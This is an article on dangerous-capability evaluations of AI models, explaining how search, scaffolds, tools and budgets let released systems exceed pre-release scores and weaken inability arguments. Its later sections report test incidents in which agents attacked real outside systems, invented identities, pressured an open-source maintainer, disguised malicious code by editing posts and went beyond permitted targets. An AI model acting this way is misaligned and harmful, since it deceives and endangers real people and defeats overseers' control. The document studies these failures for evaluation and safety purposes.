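# Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models that gain ability from search and tools after release

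## What a pre-release evaluation claims, and how retrieval can undo the claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research that a model does on its own. Developers run them before releasing a strong model, and some bring in outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Irregular, a security company. Governments also run tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute ran a preview model from Anthropic through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

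Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. Several have published policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. A model that stays below a threshold can be released without the safeguards that threshold requires.

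A pre-release evaluation score describes one model in one set-up on one date. After release, people use the model for months, with search engines, newly written documentation and tools that the testers never had, and it may then succeed at tasks it failed in the test.

### How a low score becomes an argument for release

No developer can safely test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, harmless exercises on which success should track the dangerous ability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Testers name an unacceptable outcome, list the strategies a model or its user could use to cause it, and design tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies. The result also depends on who is using the model, because good laboratory advice helps little without a laboratory. *Substantive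 Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring the risk that a model adds to the tools an actor already has.

If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer can make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states the claim strongly, describing a system too weak to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on any filter or refusal working.

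Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer picks the easiest routes to serious harm, for example a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. A model that cannot help even there is unlikely to help with anything harder.
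2. Testers choose capture-the-flag tasks (security exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag) that call on the same skills.
3. They establish how people at different skill levels score on those tasks with nothing but internet search.
4. They run the model and show that it does not lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier.
5. They show that the low score did not come from a half-hearted test.

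Any of these steps can fail. The tasks may be poor stand-ins, and Goemans and colleagues note that a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to choose tasks on which its model does badly. Clymer and colleagues add that the systems must remain incapable throughout deployment, even as they learn or as people modify them. A test on a single day cannot show that they will, and retrieval threatens this step in particular.

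OpenAI made this kind of argument for GPT-6 Astra. The company was already treating the model as High in biology because it passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests. Astra missed the threshold on all four tests for Critical, which are prediction problems. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, 0.45 against 0.75, and 12.58 against 9.40 on a measure where lower is better. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical, though it calls the thresholds preliminary.

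Other models are also close to a threshold. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic placed the model below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also claimed that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was below its threshold for automated AI research. A model closer to a threshold needs a smaller gain after release to cross it.

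### The tested model and the system in use

Training produces a model's weights, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. To act, the model also needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold passes the model a task, then runs each command the model writes and returns the output. Tools are whatever the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a browser or a debugger. Retrieval means fetching outside material, such as web pages, documents or code, while the model works on a task.

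The scaffold adds the fetched text to the model's input along with the task, so the model can use facts or methods that its weights never held. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give this kind of learning during use as a reason to distrust narrow failures. A system that barely fails at every component of a dangerous task looks safe in a test, but it could plausibly reach the required level by learning from what it reads.

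The share of a result that comes from a model's weights varies widely. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline for finding software flaws around a very small model, of 1.2 billion parameters, with hand-made components that detect and verify the flaws. The pipeline found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted. Without the hand-made components, the same model found no flaws that a crash confirmed, and two by the looser standard of citing the right line of code. This case is extreme because the model contributed so little, but the researchers also cite a benchmark of 89 computer-terminal tasks on which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80%, depending on the scaffold.

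Companies routinely change the surroundings of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. When those safeguards detect a security task, they pass it to an older model, so Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on such tasks.

On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI put the model inside "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, a browser, connected tools and the ability to delegate to subagents. OpenAI ran new tests of whether dots respect restrictions and resist malicious emails. For biology and cybersecurity, it reported no new capability scores and referred readers to the results for Astra. This gap mattered little in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already classed the model as Critical. In biology, the below-Critical finding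 now covers a system that the original tests did not include. Dots might well do no better on those prediction problems, since OpenAI built them from existing model and agent capabilities, but nobody has published a score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that earlier findings become incomplete when a deployment acquires new tools.

### A notation for test conditions

We can write a score as P(W, S, R, B), the performance of weights W in system S (the scaffold and tools), with reachable material R and budget B. The budget covers time, computation and the number of attempts.

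A test fixes all four on one date. After release, only W has to stay fixed, and the developer controls only part of the rest. OpenAI, for example, decides what a dot can do but doesn't control what people publish on the web.

A change in B alone can reverse a result. In one security test, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, and asked it to break into a widely used, hardened browser. The model first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and took another 12 hours to break into the official release. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure for the same weights.

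Published results often leave these conditions out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Of the papers whose full text they examined, 18.4% gave the date of evaluation. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. They argue that a capability claim without such details is really about a testing configuration.

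### Two errors behind one low score

Suppose a model scores below the threshold in the test and a user later gets it above the threshold. One possible explanation is an elicitation gap, the difference between the performance the test recorded and the best anyone could have obtained from the same model at that time. The testers missed a better S or a larger B, perhaps because they used a clumsy prompt or made too few attempts. The other possible explanation is capability drift, a change after release in what a deployed system can do. Here S, R or B changed, for example because someone wrote a better tool or a useful document appeared online.

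Let M be the recorded score, P₀ the best obtainable score on the test date, and P₁ the best obtainable score on some later date. Then:

- elicitation gap = P₀ − M
- capability drift = P₁ − P₀
- P₁ = M + elicitation gap + capability drift

This assumes that the model could access everything during the test that users could access on that date. If it couldn't, the test had a different access condition (what a model may access during a test), and some of the shortfall is due to that choice.

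A hypothetical case shows why the distinction matters. Two developers each test a model on 100 tasks with a threshold of 60, and each model scores 30. A year later, users get a score of 65 from each model.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score (M) | 30 | 30 |
| Best obtainable on the test date (P₀) | 65 | 30 |
| Best obtainable a year later (P₁) | 65 | 65 |
| Elicitation gap | 35 | 0 |
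| Capability drift | 0 | 35 |

Developer A gave its model one attempt per task in a crude scaffold. Ten attempts in a better scaffold, which already existed, would have produced 65 passes, so the model was already over the threshold at release. Developer B's testers fully elicited their model's abilities. Some months later, a software project published full documentation for a program that many of the tasks depend on, and the model, which could now look things up, passed 35 more tasks.

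Developer A needs a better test before release, since repeating the old one every month would return 30 each time. Developer B would have gained nothing from more effort on the test before release. It needs some allowance for later gains, and a new test when the documentation appears. Neither developer can tell from the score of 30 which position it is in. To find out, they would have to run a thorough new test using only the scaffolds, tools and documents that existed on the original date.

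Real cases can be hard to classify, even in hindsight. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a now-outdated OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, it at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The increase was an elicitation gap if a capable team could have built that scaffold at the time of the first test, but drift if the scaffold depended on techniques developed only afterwards.

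Developers' stated procedures deal more readily with the elicitation gap than with tools released after testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to prepare the version it tests with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" in mind. That preparation cannot cover tools that do not exist yet. The company also says it accounts for possible further gains from automated AI research, though the assessment asks for more detail on how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, warns more directly that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released later. Its list of good practices includes treating a result as valid for a limited time.

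### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model completes a task, it has shown that it can do so with that S, R and B, and anyone who can assemble the same conditions should expect a similar result. A failure supports inability only if later users will have no better scaffold, richer material or larger budget than the testers had. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way of knowing when they have found everything the model can do. OpenAI also calls its own results "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

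In Astra's security tests, for example, Irregular gave the model no public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own experts gave it web access and many hours, it broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets differed, so these results don't show that web access made the difference. OpenAI still classed the model as Critical, and the failures under narrower conditions were no reason to do otherwise.

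Successes can also mislead. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test that uses publicly known flaws, and OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to past flaws inflated the score. A success also reflects the whole system rather than the model alone, as the pipeline around the 1.2-billion-parameter model shows.

Underestimating a model's abilities is also worse than overestimating them. A developer that overestimates its model adds unnecessary safeguards and irritates some users, whereas one that underestimates it releases a dangerous system without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI deliberately errs toward overestimating in some biology tests by counting refusals as correct answers. On one set of troubleshooting questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

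The harm from underestimating a model's abilities depends partly on whether the developer can still act. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it or take it offline. Once the weights are public, as Goemans and colleagues point out, people can copy and redistribute them, and the developer has no effective way to withdraw the model. An inability argument for an open model therefore has to hold for every scaffold and document that appears while people are still using it.

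## How a released model gains ability without retraining

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so any new ability has to come from outside them. Retrieval is the easiest source to follow step by step, and an ordinary programming task can show how it works.

### One pass through the retrieval loop

Suppose someone asks a coding agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it write and run programs) to build a search box for a collection of recipes. The agent must use a software library (a package of ready-made functions) released after the model's training ended. The search box should also support stemming, so that typing "bake" finds "baking". The work might go as follows.

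1. The agent notices that it doesn't know the library and decides to look it up.
2. It writes a search query and picks one of the results.
3. The scaffold adds the manual page to the model's input. The page gives the name of the stemming function and a short example.
4. The agent adapts the example and runs its program.
5. The program crashes, and the scaffold returns an error message about a missing language setting.
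6. The agent works out what the message means, searches for the list of languages and corrects the program.
7. It tries a few searches, compares the results with the request and stops.

A manual page, an error message or a list of languages can give a model knowledge that its weights lack. The weights must still provide the skills to notice what is missing, word a query, pick out the relevant passage, turn it into working code, diagnose errors and judge when the job is done.

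Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, measured a model's knowledge of new functions separately from its skill at using documentation. They collected functions that Python libraries had added or changed since the end of 2023, and kept the tasks that a small coding model failed three times out of three without documentation. When they supplied the function's name, the share of tasks on which the model picked the wrong function fell from 83.1% to 41.9%. Adding a description of the function's inputs cut mistakes in those inputs from 19.4% to 6.6%. With full documentation, the model solved 71.4% of the tasks. They then trained the model on some of the functions and tested it on others. It still solved at most 2.3% of the tasks without documentation, but its success rate with documentation rose from 71.3% to as much as 85.3%.

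Documents do little for a model that lacks the skills to use them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks that came with all the new information they needed, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

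The strength of an inability argument depends on why the model failed. A model that failed because it had never seen a certain fact may pass as soon as someone publishes it, while one that can't apply what it reads will probably keep failing longer.

The search can also go wrong. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a local copy of each library and recorded how they looked things up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort searched for "Stemmer" but kept only the first 100 lines of the results, which cut off the relevant entries. It concluded that the library had no stemming and scored 0. At medium and high effort, the same model used the feature in all six attempts and scored between 79 and 96. Agents in these tests mostly searched for function names they already expected to find, and at most a fifth of their search terms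 shared a word with the task, so they could easily miss a feature whose name they didn't know.

The scaffold matters most when something fails. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 responses to errors and found that the model started 180 of them without prompting from the scaffold. Whether the model recovered often depended on whether the scaffold passed the error back in a usable form. One scaffold set no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished, so the model received no error message.

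In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied 557 real coding sessions and found that agents usually consulted documentation on their own initiative (70.2% of cases) rather than after a failure (7.5%). Their data covered only files inside the project, so these figures exclude web searches.

A scaffold can also do some of the steps a model would otherwise do itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a module that searches the web for a library's official documentation, extracts the lines of code that show how to use the library and discards the explanations. A model in that scaffold therefore needs less skill at searching.

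### Six routes to higher performance

The table uses the notation from the previous section, where S is the scaffold and tools, R is the reachable material, and B is the budget.

| Route | What changes | Who controls it | How fast it can happen | Could the evaluator have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People publish new material | R | Anyone who publishes | Hours or days | That something will appear, but rarely what |
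| Search indexes and retrievers improve | S, and R if the index grows | Search companies, or the developer | Overnight | Largely, by handing the model the right documents |
| The developer adds tools or connectors | S, and often R | The developer | On a date the developer picks | Yes, inside the company |
| Outsiders write better scaffolds or instruction files | S | Anyone with access to the model | Days to months, and copies spread at once | Only in outline |
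| Memory builds up across sessions | R | Users and the agent itself | Weeks or months of use | That it will grow, but not what it will hold |
| Users spend more computing on each task | B | Users, within the developer's limits | At once | Mostly, by testing at several budgets |

New material is often published for reasons unrelated to AI. A software project writes a manual for its human users, and every model with a search tool can then read it. Such material helps most on subjects the model learned little about in training. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) reports that documentation improved models' use of less common libraries by 83% to 220%. An evaluator can find out about some planned releases, such as the next version of a program, but can't test a model on material that hasn't been written yet.

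Better retrieval can raise performance without any new documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed document collection, so researchers can change only the retriever (the program that picks documents for a query). On that benchmark, *AgentIR* (2026) raised one agent's accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, to 66.27%, with a retriever that uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query.

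An evaluator can estimate this kind of gain in advance. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the small model solved 71.4% of tasks when given the right documentation directly and 51.0% when a retriever had to find it among many other entries. A perfect retriever could therefore have added about 20 points. About a third of that gap remained on tasks where the retriever found the right function, perhaps because the model also received irrelevant text or only part of the documentation.

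The developer has the most control over tools and connectors, which link a model to a user's email, files or databases. It knows its product plans and can test a new tool before switching it on. It may still launch a product without publishing new capability scores, as OpenAI did with dots. Outside testers can prepare only for the tools the developer tells them about.

Scaffolds change constantly, but most changes add little. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research showing that popular coding scaffolds ship more than two releases a day, and that 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's score but nearly doubled the amount of text it processed. An evaluator who reran every test after every release would waste most of the effort.

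Some scaffolds make a large difference, and models now write them for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Every scaffold raised its scores on four benchmarks well above its scores without one, and many raised them above those of the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. The release of a new model can therefore improve an older one, through scaffolds that testers could not have tried before the new model existed.

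Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, are text files in a project that contain directions for agents working there. They are much easier to write than scaffolds. They made up 35.4% of the documentation use that Gao and Chen recorded, compared with 1.3% for reference pages on a library's functions. Another 25.1% involved the agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs, which are a simple form of memory.

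An agent's memory is hard to reproduce in a test. After three months on one project, an agent may have notes on what it tried, what failed and why. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on models that learn during use, suggests that testers could invent memories of the same size. It would be much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work, and each test would cost more.

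Extra computing can also lead a model to use more of the material available to it. When Orlanski and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of tests its programs passed rose from 51.4% to 84.5%, and the model read about 15 library files per task instead of 2. The files were already available at low effort, so a tester who tried only that setting would have left an elicitation gap. Extra computing counts as capability drift only when users could not buy it on the test date but could later, for example because the price fell or the developer raised a limit.

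### Inference, systems and asset gains

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call improvements of this kind non-model gains, meaning gains in ability that don't come from a better base model. They divide these into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

Inference gain comes from using more computation while a model works on a task. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Inference gain narrows the gap between the best models and those just behind them, some of which have public weights.

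Systems gain is the ability a model gets from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds, teams of agents and further training for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber-espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues think that most systems built on top of a model add little of importance. The few exceptions worry them because building a scaffold costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is known.

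Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers could not get, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. Only a few actors hold such assets, and according to the paper, the size of the effect is hard to judge. The paper's evidence that governments will combine models with these assets is indirect, mainly the growing number of partnerships between AI companies and national security bodies.

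Most of the six routes fit these categories. More computing per task is an inference gain, while better retrievers, tools, scaffolds and written memory are systems gains. New public material has no obvious place because it isn't restricted and nobody has changed the system, which is an awkward omission for a model that can search the web. Further training for a narrow purpose also counts as a systems gain, but it isn't one of the six routes because it changes the weights.

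The paper treats continual learning as a possible future source of gains in ability. In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while people use it. Most current models don't work this way, partly because a neural network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones.

### Whether the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold or extra computing can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. If the base model is the limit, careful testing before release should still catch most of the danger.

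Several recent comparisons support the objection. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds on 45 difficult software repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 36 to 38 of them in each scaffold, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 10 to 15. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models ranked in the same order on AI research tasks in all three scaffold settings it compared. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 10% in each of four scaffolds.

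In that same study, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in one scaffold and 57% in another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three Claude models on a benchmark for general assistants. With results affected by a bug excluded, the most capable model had the widest spread between scaffolds on the harder questions, at 28 percentage points. This may be because a stronger model has more ability for a scaffold to draw out. That would be a problem for evaluators, whose most important tests are on the strongest models.

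A large difference between scaffolds can come from a bad scaffold as easily as from a good one. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Small differences are also limited evidence. Liu and Han compared finished products for general programming, not systems that experts had designed for one dangerous task. They also cut the agents off from the web, so their results can't show what new material would add.

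Goemans and colleagues reply that more actors can reach a given level of ability even if the highest achievable level stays the same. They accept that testing the base model is still useful, and argue for adding other forms of oversight.

This reply is stronger for some thresholds than for others. A cheap scaffold that let novices do a specialist's work would matter a great deal for OpenAI's High threshold in biology. For the part of its Critical threshold that concerns experts, the highest achievable level of ability matters more than how many people can reach a lower level.

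Better base models also spread ability to more people. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. More actors would reach a given level of ability within months even if nobody improved a scaffold, so a growing number of capable actors would not by itself show that improvements outside the model were responsible.

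To settle the objection, researchers could keep an old model and test it every few months with the best scaffolds, documents and budgets then available, alongside a newer model in the same conditions. If the old model's scores levelled off well below the newer one's, the base model would be the limit. If they kept rising and passed a threshold that the model had missed at release, the objection would fail for that threshold. Researchers would need to repeat each test, since Liu and Han cite a case in which ten identical runs differed by up to 6 points. To test the reply, they would instead measure how much money and expertise a person needs to reach a fixed score with a fixed model, and how quickly those requirements fall.

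UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closest to the first of these comparisons. For software engineering tasks, it plots the best model of each period in a minimal scaffold against the best agent built by then. Historically, the newest models in the minimal scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation, so a good scaffold helped at least about as much as moving up one generation of models. The best agents' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since shrunk. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models.

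### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. They update their models in separate rounds and can test each new version before release. This sequence depends on freezing the weights, which ensures that users receive the same model that the testers examined.

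Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Normally, its developers would collect feedback for some months, train a second version and test that one too. Under continual learning, CodeBot's weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, and after six months nobody is using the model the testers evaluated. CodeBot may have learned about software attacks from security researchers with legitimate questions. It may also refuse less often, because most users who argued with its refusals had good reasons.

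Barez distinguishes changing a model's weights from retrieval and stored memory, which leave the weights unchanged. Someone can delete a retrieved document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

All six routes can add to what a deployed system can do while its weights stay frozen. Barez's account, in which an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update, is therefore fair for what the weights contain but too generous for what the system can do. An agent that keeps notes between sessions already learns in a limited way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats the difference between this and fuller continual learning as a matter of degree, from the mild case of a short text file that people can read and erase to the severe case of unlimited changes to weights that nobody can interpret.

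The essay also points out that when developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data, a current model can still look it up, but it can take in and combine only a limited amount while working on a task. A model that learned continually could absorb the material over many sessions and would then no longer need to look it up.

Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still some way off. If it arrives, constant testing may not be enough to keep evaluations current, because the model would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

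## Choosing what the model may reach during the test

Testers can decide how much of today's material a model may reach, though they can't give it documents that nobody has written yet. Their choice of access sets R in P(W, S, R, B) for the test date. It also affects people outside the test, because an agent with an ordinary internet connection can attack websites and send messages as well as read pages.

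### Four access conditions

In a closed-book test, the model's only information is the task and what its weights hold. It may still use a scaffold and tools such as a debugger, as long as none of them brings in outside material. A failure shows that the model couldn't do the task from memory and reasoning in that set-up, but not how it would do with a manual.

Testers can save a fixed set of web pages, papers or software packages and let the model search only those. The research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus works this way. Anyone who repeats the test can use identical material, so a change in the score must come from the model, the system, the budget or chance. The set is hard to choose because building it around a known solution may give the model too much help, while leaving out a useful manual gives it too little.

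With a filtered live web, the model can search current pages, but evaluators either block certain sites or allow only approved ones. The model can visit any site a user could if the live web is open.

| Access condition | What it measures | Can someone repeat it? | Match with later use | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | What the weights and tools achieve alone | Yes | Poor, if users can search | The score understates what the released system can do |
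| Fixed document set | How well the model uses known material | Yes, if the testers keep the copies | As good as the selection | The selection gives too much or too little help |
| Filtered live web | Performance with current material, minus the blocked sites | Partly, if the testers save every page the model opens | Fairly good | The filter misses pages with answers, or blocks useful ones |
| Open live web | Performance with everything online that day | No | Closest | The model finds answers, or acts against real people and organisations |

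These conditions describe what a model can read, but testers must also decide what it can do. OpenAI separated the two in deep research, a 2025 product that searched the web and wrote reports. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model could browse widely, but the tool it used to run its own code had no internet access. OpenAI also stopped it from constructing arbitrary web addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. An agent with a command line and an ordinary connection has none of these limits. It can open accounts, post messages and probe other people's computers. Two tests "with internet access" can therefore pose very different risks to outsiders.

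### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing to find its best performance. Browsing complicated the cybersecurity tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises, because some solutions were online. OpenAI therefore computed a deliberately generous estimate that included attempts in which the model might have found a solution online. Even on that estimate, no model reached the company's high-risk threshold. This is a sound way to use a permissive test condition, because evaluators don't need to determine which successes were genuine if the score stays below the threshold with every doubtful one counted.

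Less than five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate a browser and run commands. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with a version of o3, an earlier model, that could also browse. In its tests of factual accuracy, OpenAI explains that the agent can always browse, so a fair comparison needs an o3 that can too. On questions about people, the agent was right 94.3% of the time and o3 with browsing 96.6%. OpenAI notes that o3 did better here than in the results it first published, which came from tests without browsing. Comparing the agent with those older results would have made a gain from web access look like an improvement in the model.

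Giving the old and new models the same access shows what the new model adds. A capability threshold concerns what the released system can do, so testing against it requires the access that users will have. OpenAI's cybersecurity results for the agent don't fit that purpose well, because OpenAI relied on runs without browsing, while the product could always browse. It had a good reason to do so, since the tasks were public and the models might have looked up solutions. In those runs, the agent performed about as well as o3 and fell below OpenAI's High threshold.

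By September 2026, OpenAI was using several access conditions for one model. The table shows what it states for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Access that OpenAI states |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym, on turning known software flaws into working attacks | Offline throughout |
| Irregular's security tests | No public internet |
| Expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Web access |
| Viral packaging prediction (biology, Critical threshold) | Web search |
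| PostTrainBench Lite, on improving a small AI model | Internet access |
| Four laboratory troubleshooting tests (biology, High threshold) | Not stated |

OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that also stops the agent from installing software during a run. OpenAI says these limits make cheating harder and leave fewer ways to break out of the test environment. Anthropic also reports ExploitGym results for Claude Mythos 5.1, but the two companies' scores are comparable only if both kept their agents offline.

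The missing information in the last row probably made no difference to Astra's classification, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High, but it makes the scores harder to compare with others. In 2025, OpenAI saw some benefit from browsing on one of these four tests, which covers knowledge specialists rarely write down. On another, about errors in published laboratory protocols, the agent with browsing had the best score of any model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also describes the protocol test without a browsing condition.

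The gap matters more near the Critical threshold. OpenAI states that Astra could search the web for only one of the four Critical biology tests, the packaging prediction. For the other three, it describes the data and, in one case, the analysis software, but doesn't say whether the model could search. Those three tests use unpublished measurements, so a search couldn't have returned the answers, but it might have found helpful background, which OpenAI's dots can look up.

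### What internet access cost in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It carried out 122 runs across seven models. In each run, an agent had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did in such tests.

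AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained line of activity.

In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also contacted people directly and tried to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. A maintainer rejected the contribution, and a member of the public who suspected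 the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. Nobody had told them to deceive people or forbidden it. OpenAI (2026) notes in its own account of the incident that the instructions identified the simulated networks as targets and listed some systems as off limits, but never explained how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive methods, but this can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

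The incident also damaged the measurement. One agent publicly offered to work with other agents on the same challenge, and left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Sol reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. Testers normally treat repeated runs as separate attempts by the same system, but on the open web an early run can leave behind things that help a later one.

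Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers, was running capture-the-flag tests that it meant to isolate from the internet. It told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model mistook the real site for part of the exercise, broke in through a basic security flaw, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular paused the tests and told the people affected.

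Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them a live connection. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but it judged the conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

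OpenAI had also disclosed an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI cites it as a case of unusually severe misaligned behaviour by earlier models. The company responded with strict controls on training and evaluation, and built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that Astra never did.

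Astra did worse in a test that AISI based on the recent incidents. AISI placed it in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real systems. It attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. Testers can hardly rely on that uncertainty when the connection is real. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test is therefore a poor reason to relax containment.

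### What a restricted test gives up

AISI used to grant internet access by default in its cyber ranges, but now requires testers to justify it each time. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. The new rule protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a capable attacker can read anything online, rent servers and deceive people. A model's failure under restricted access is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

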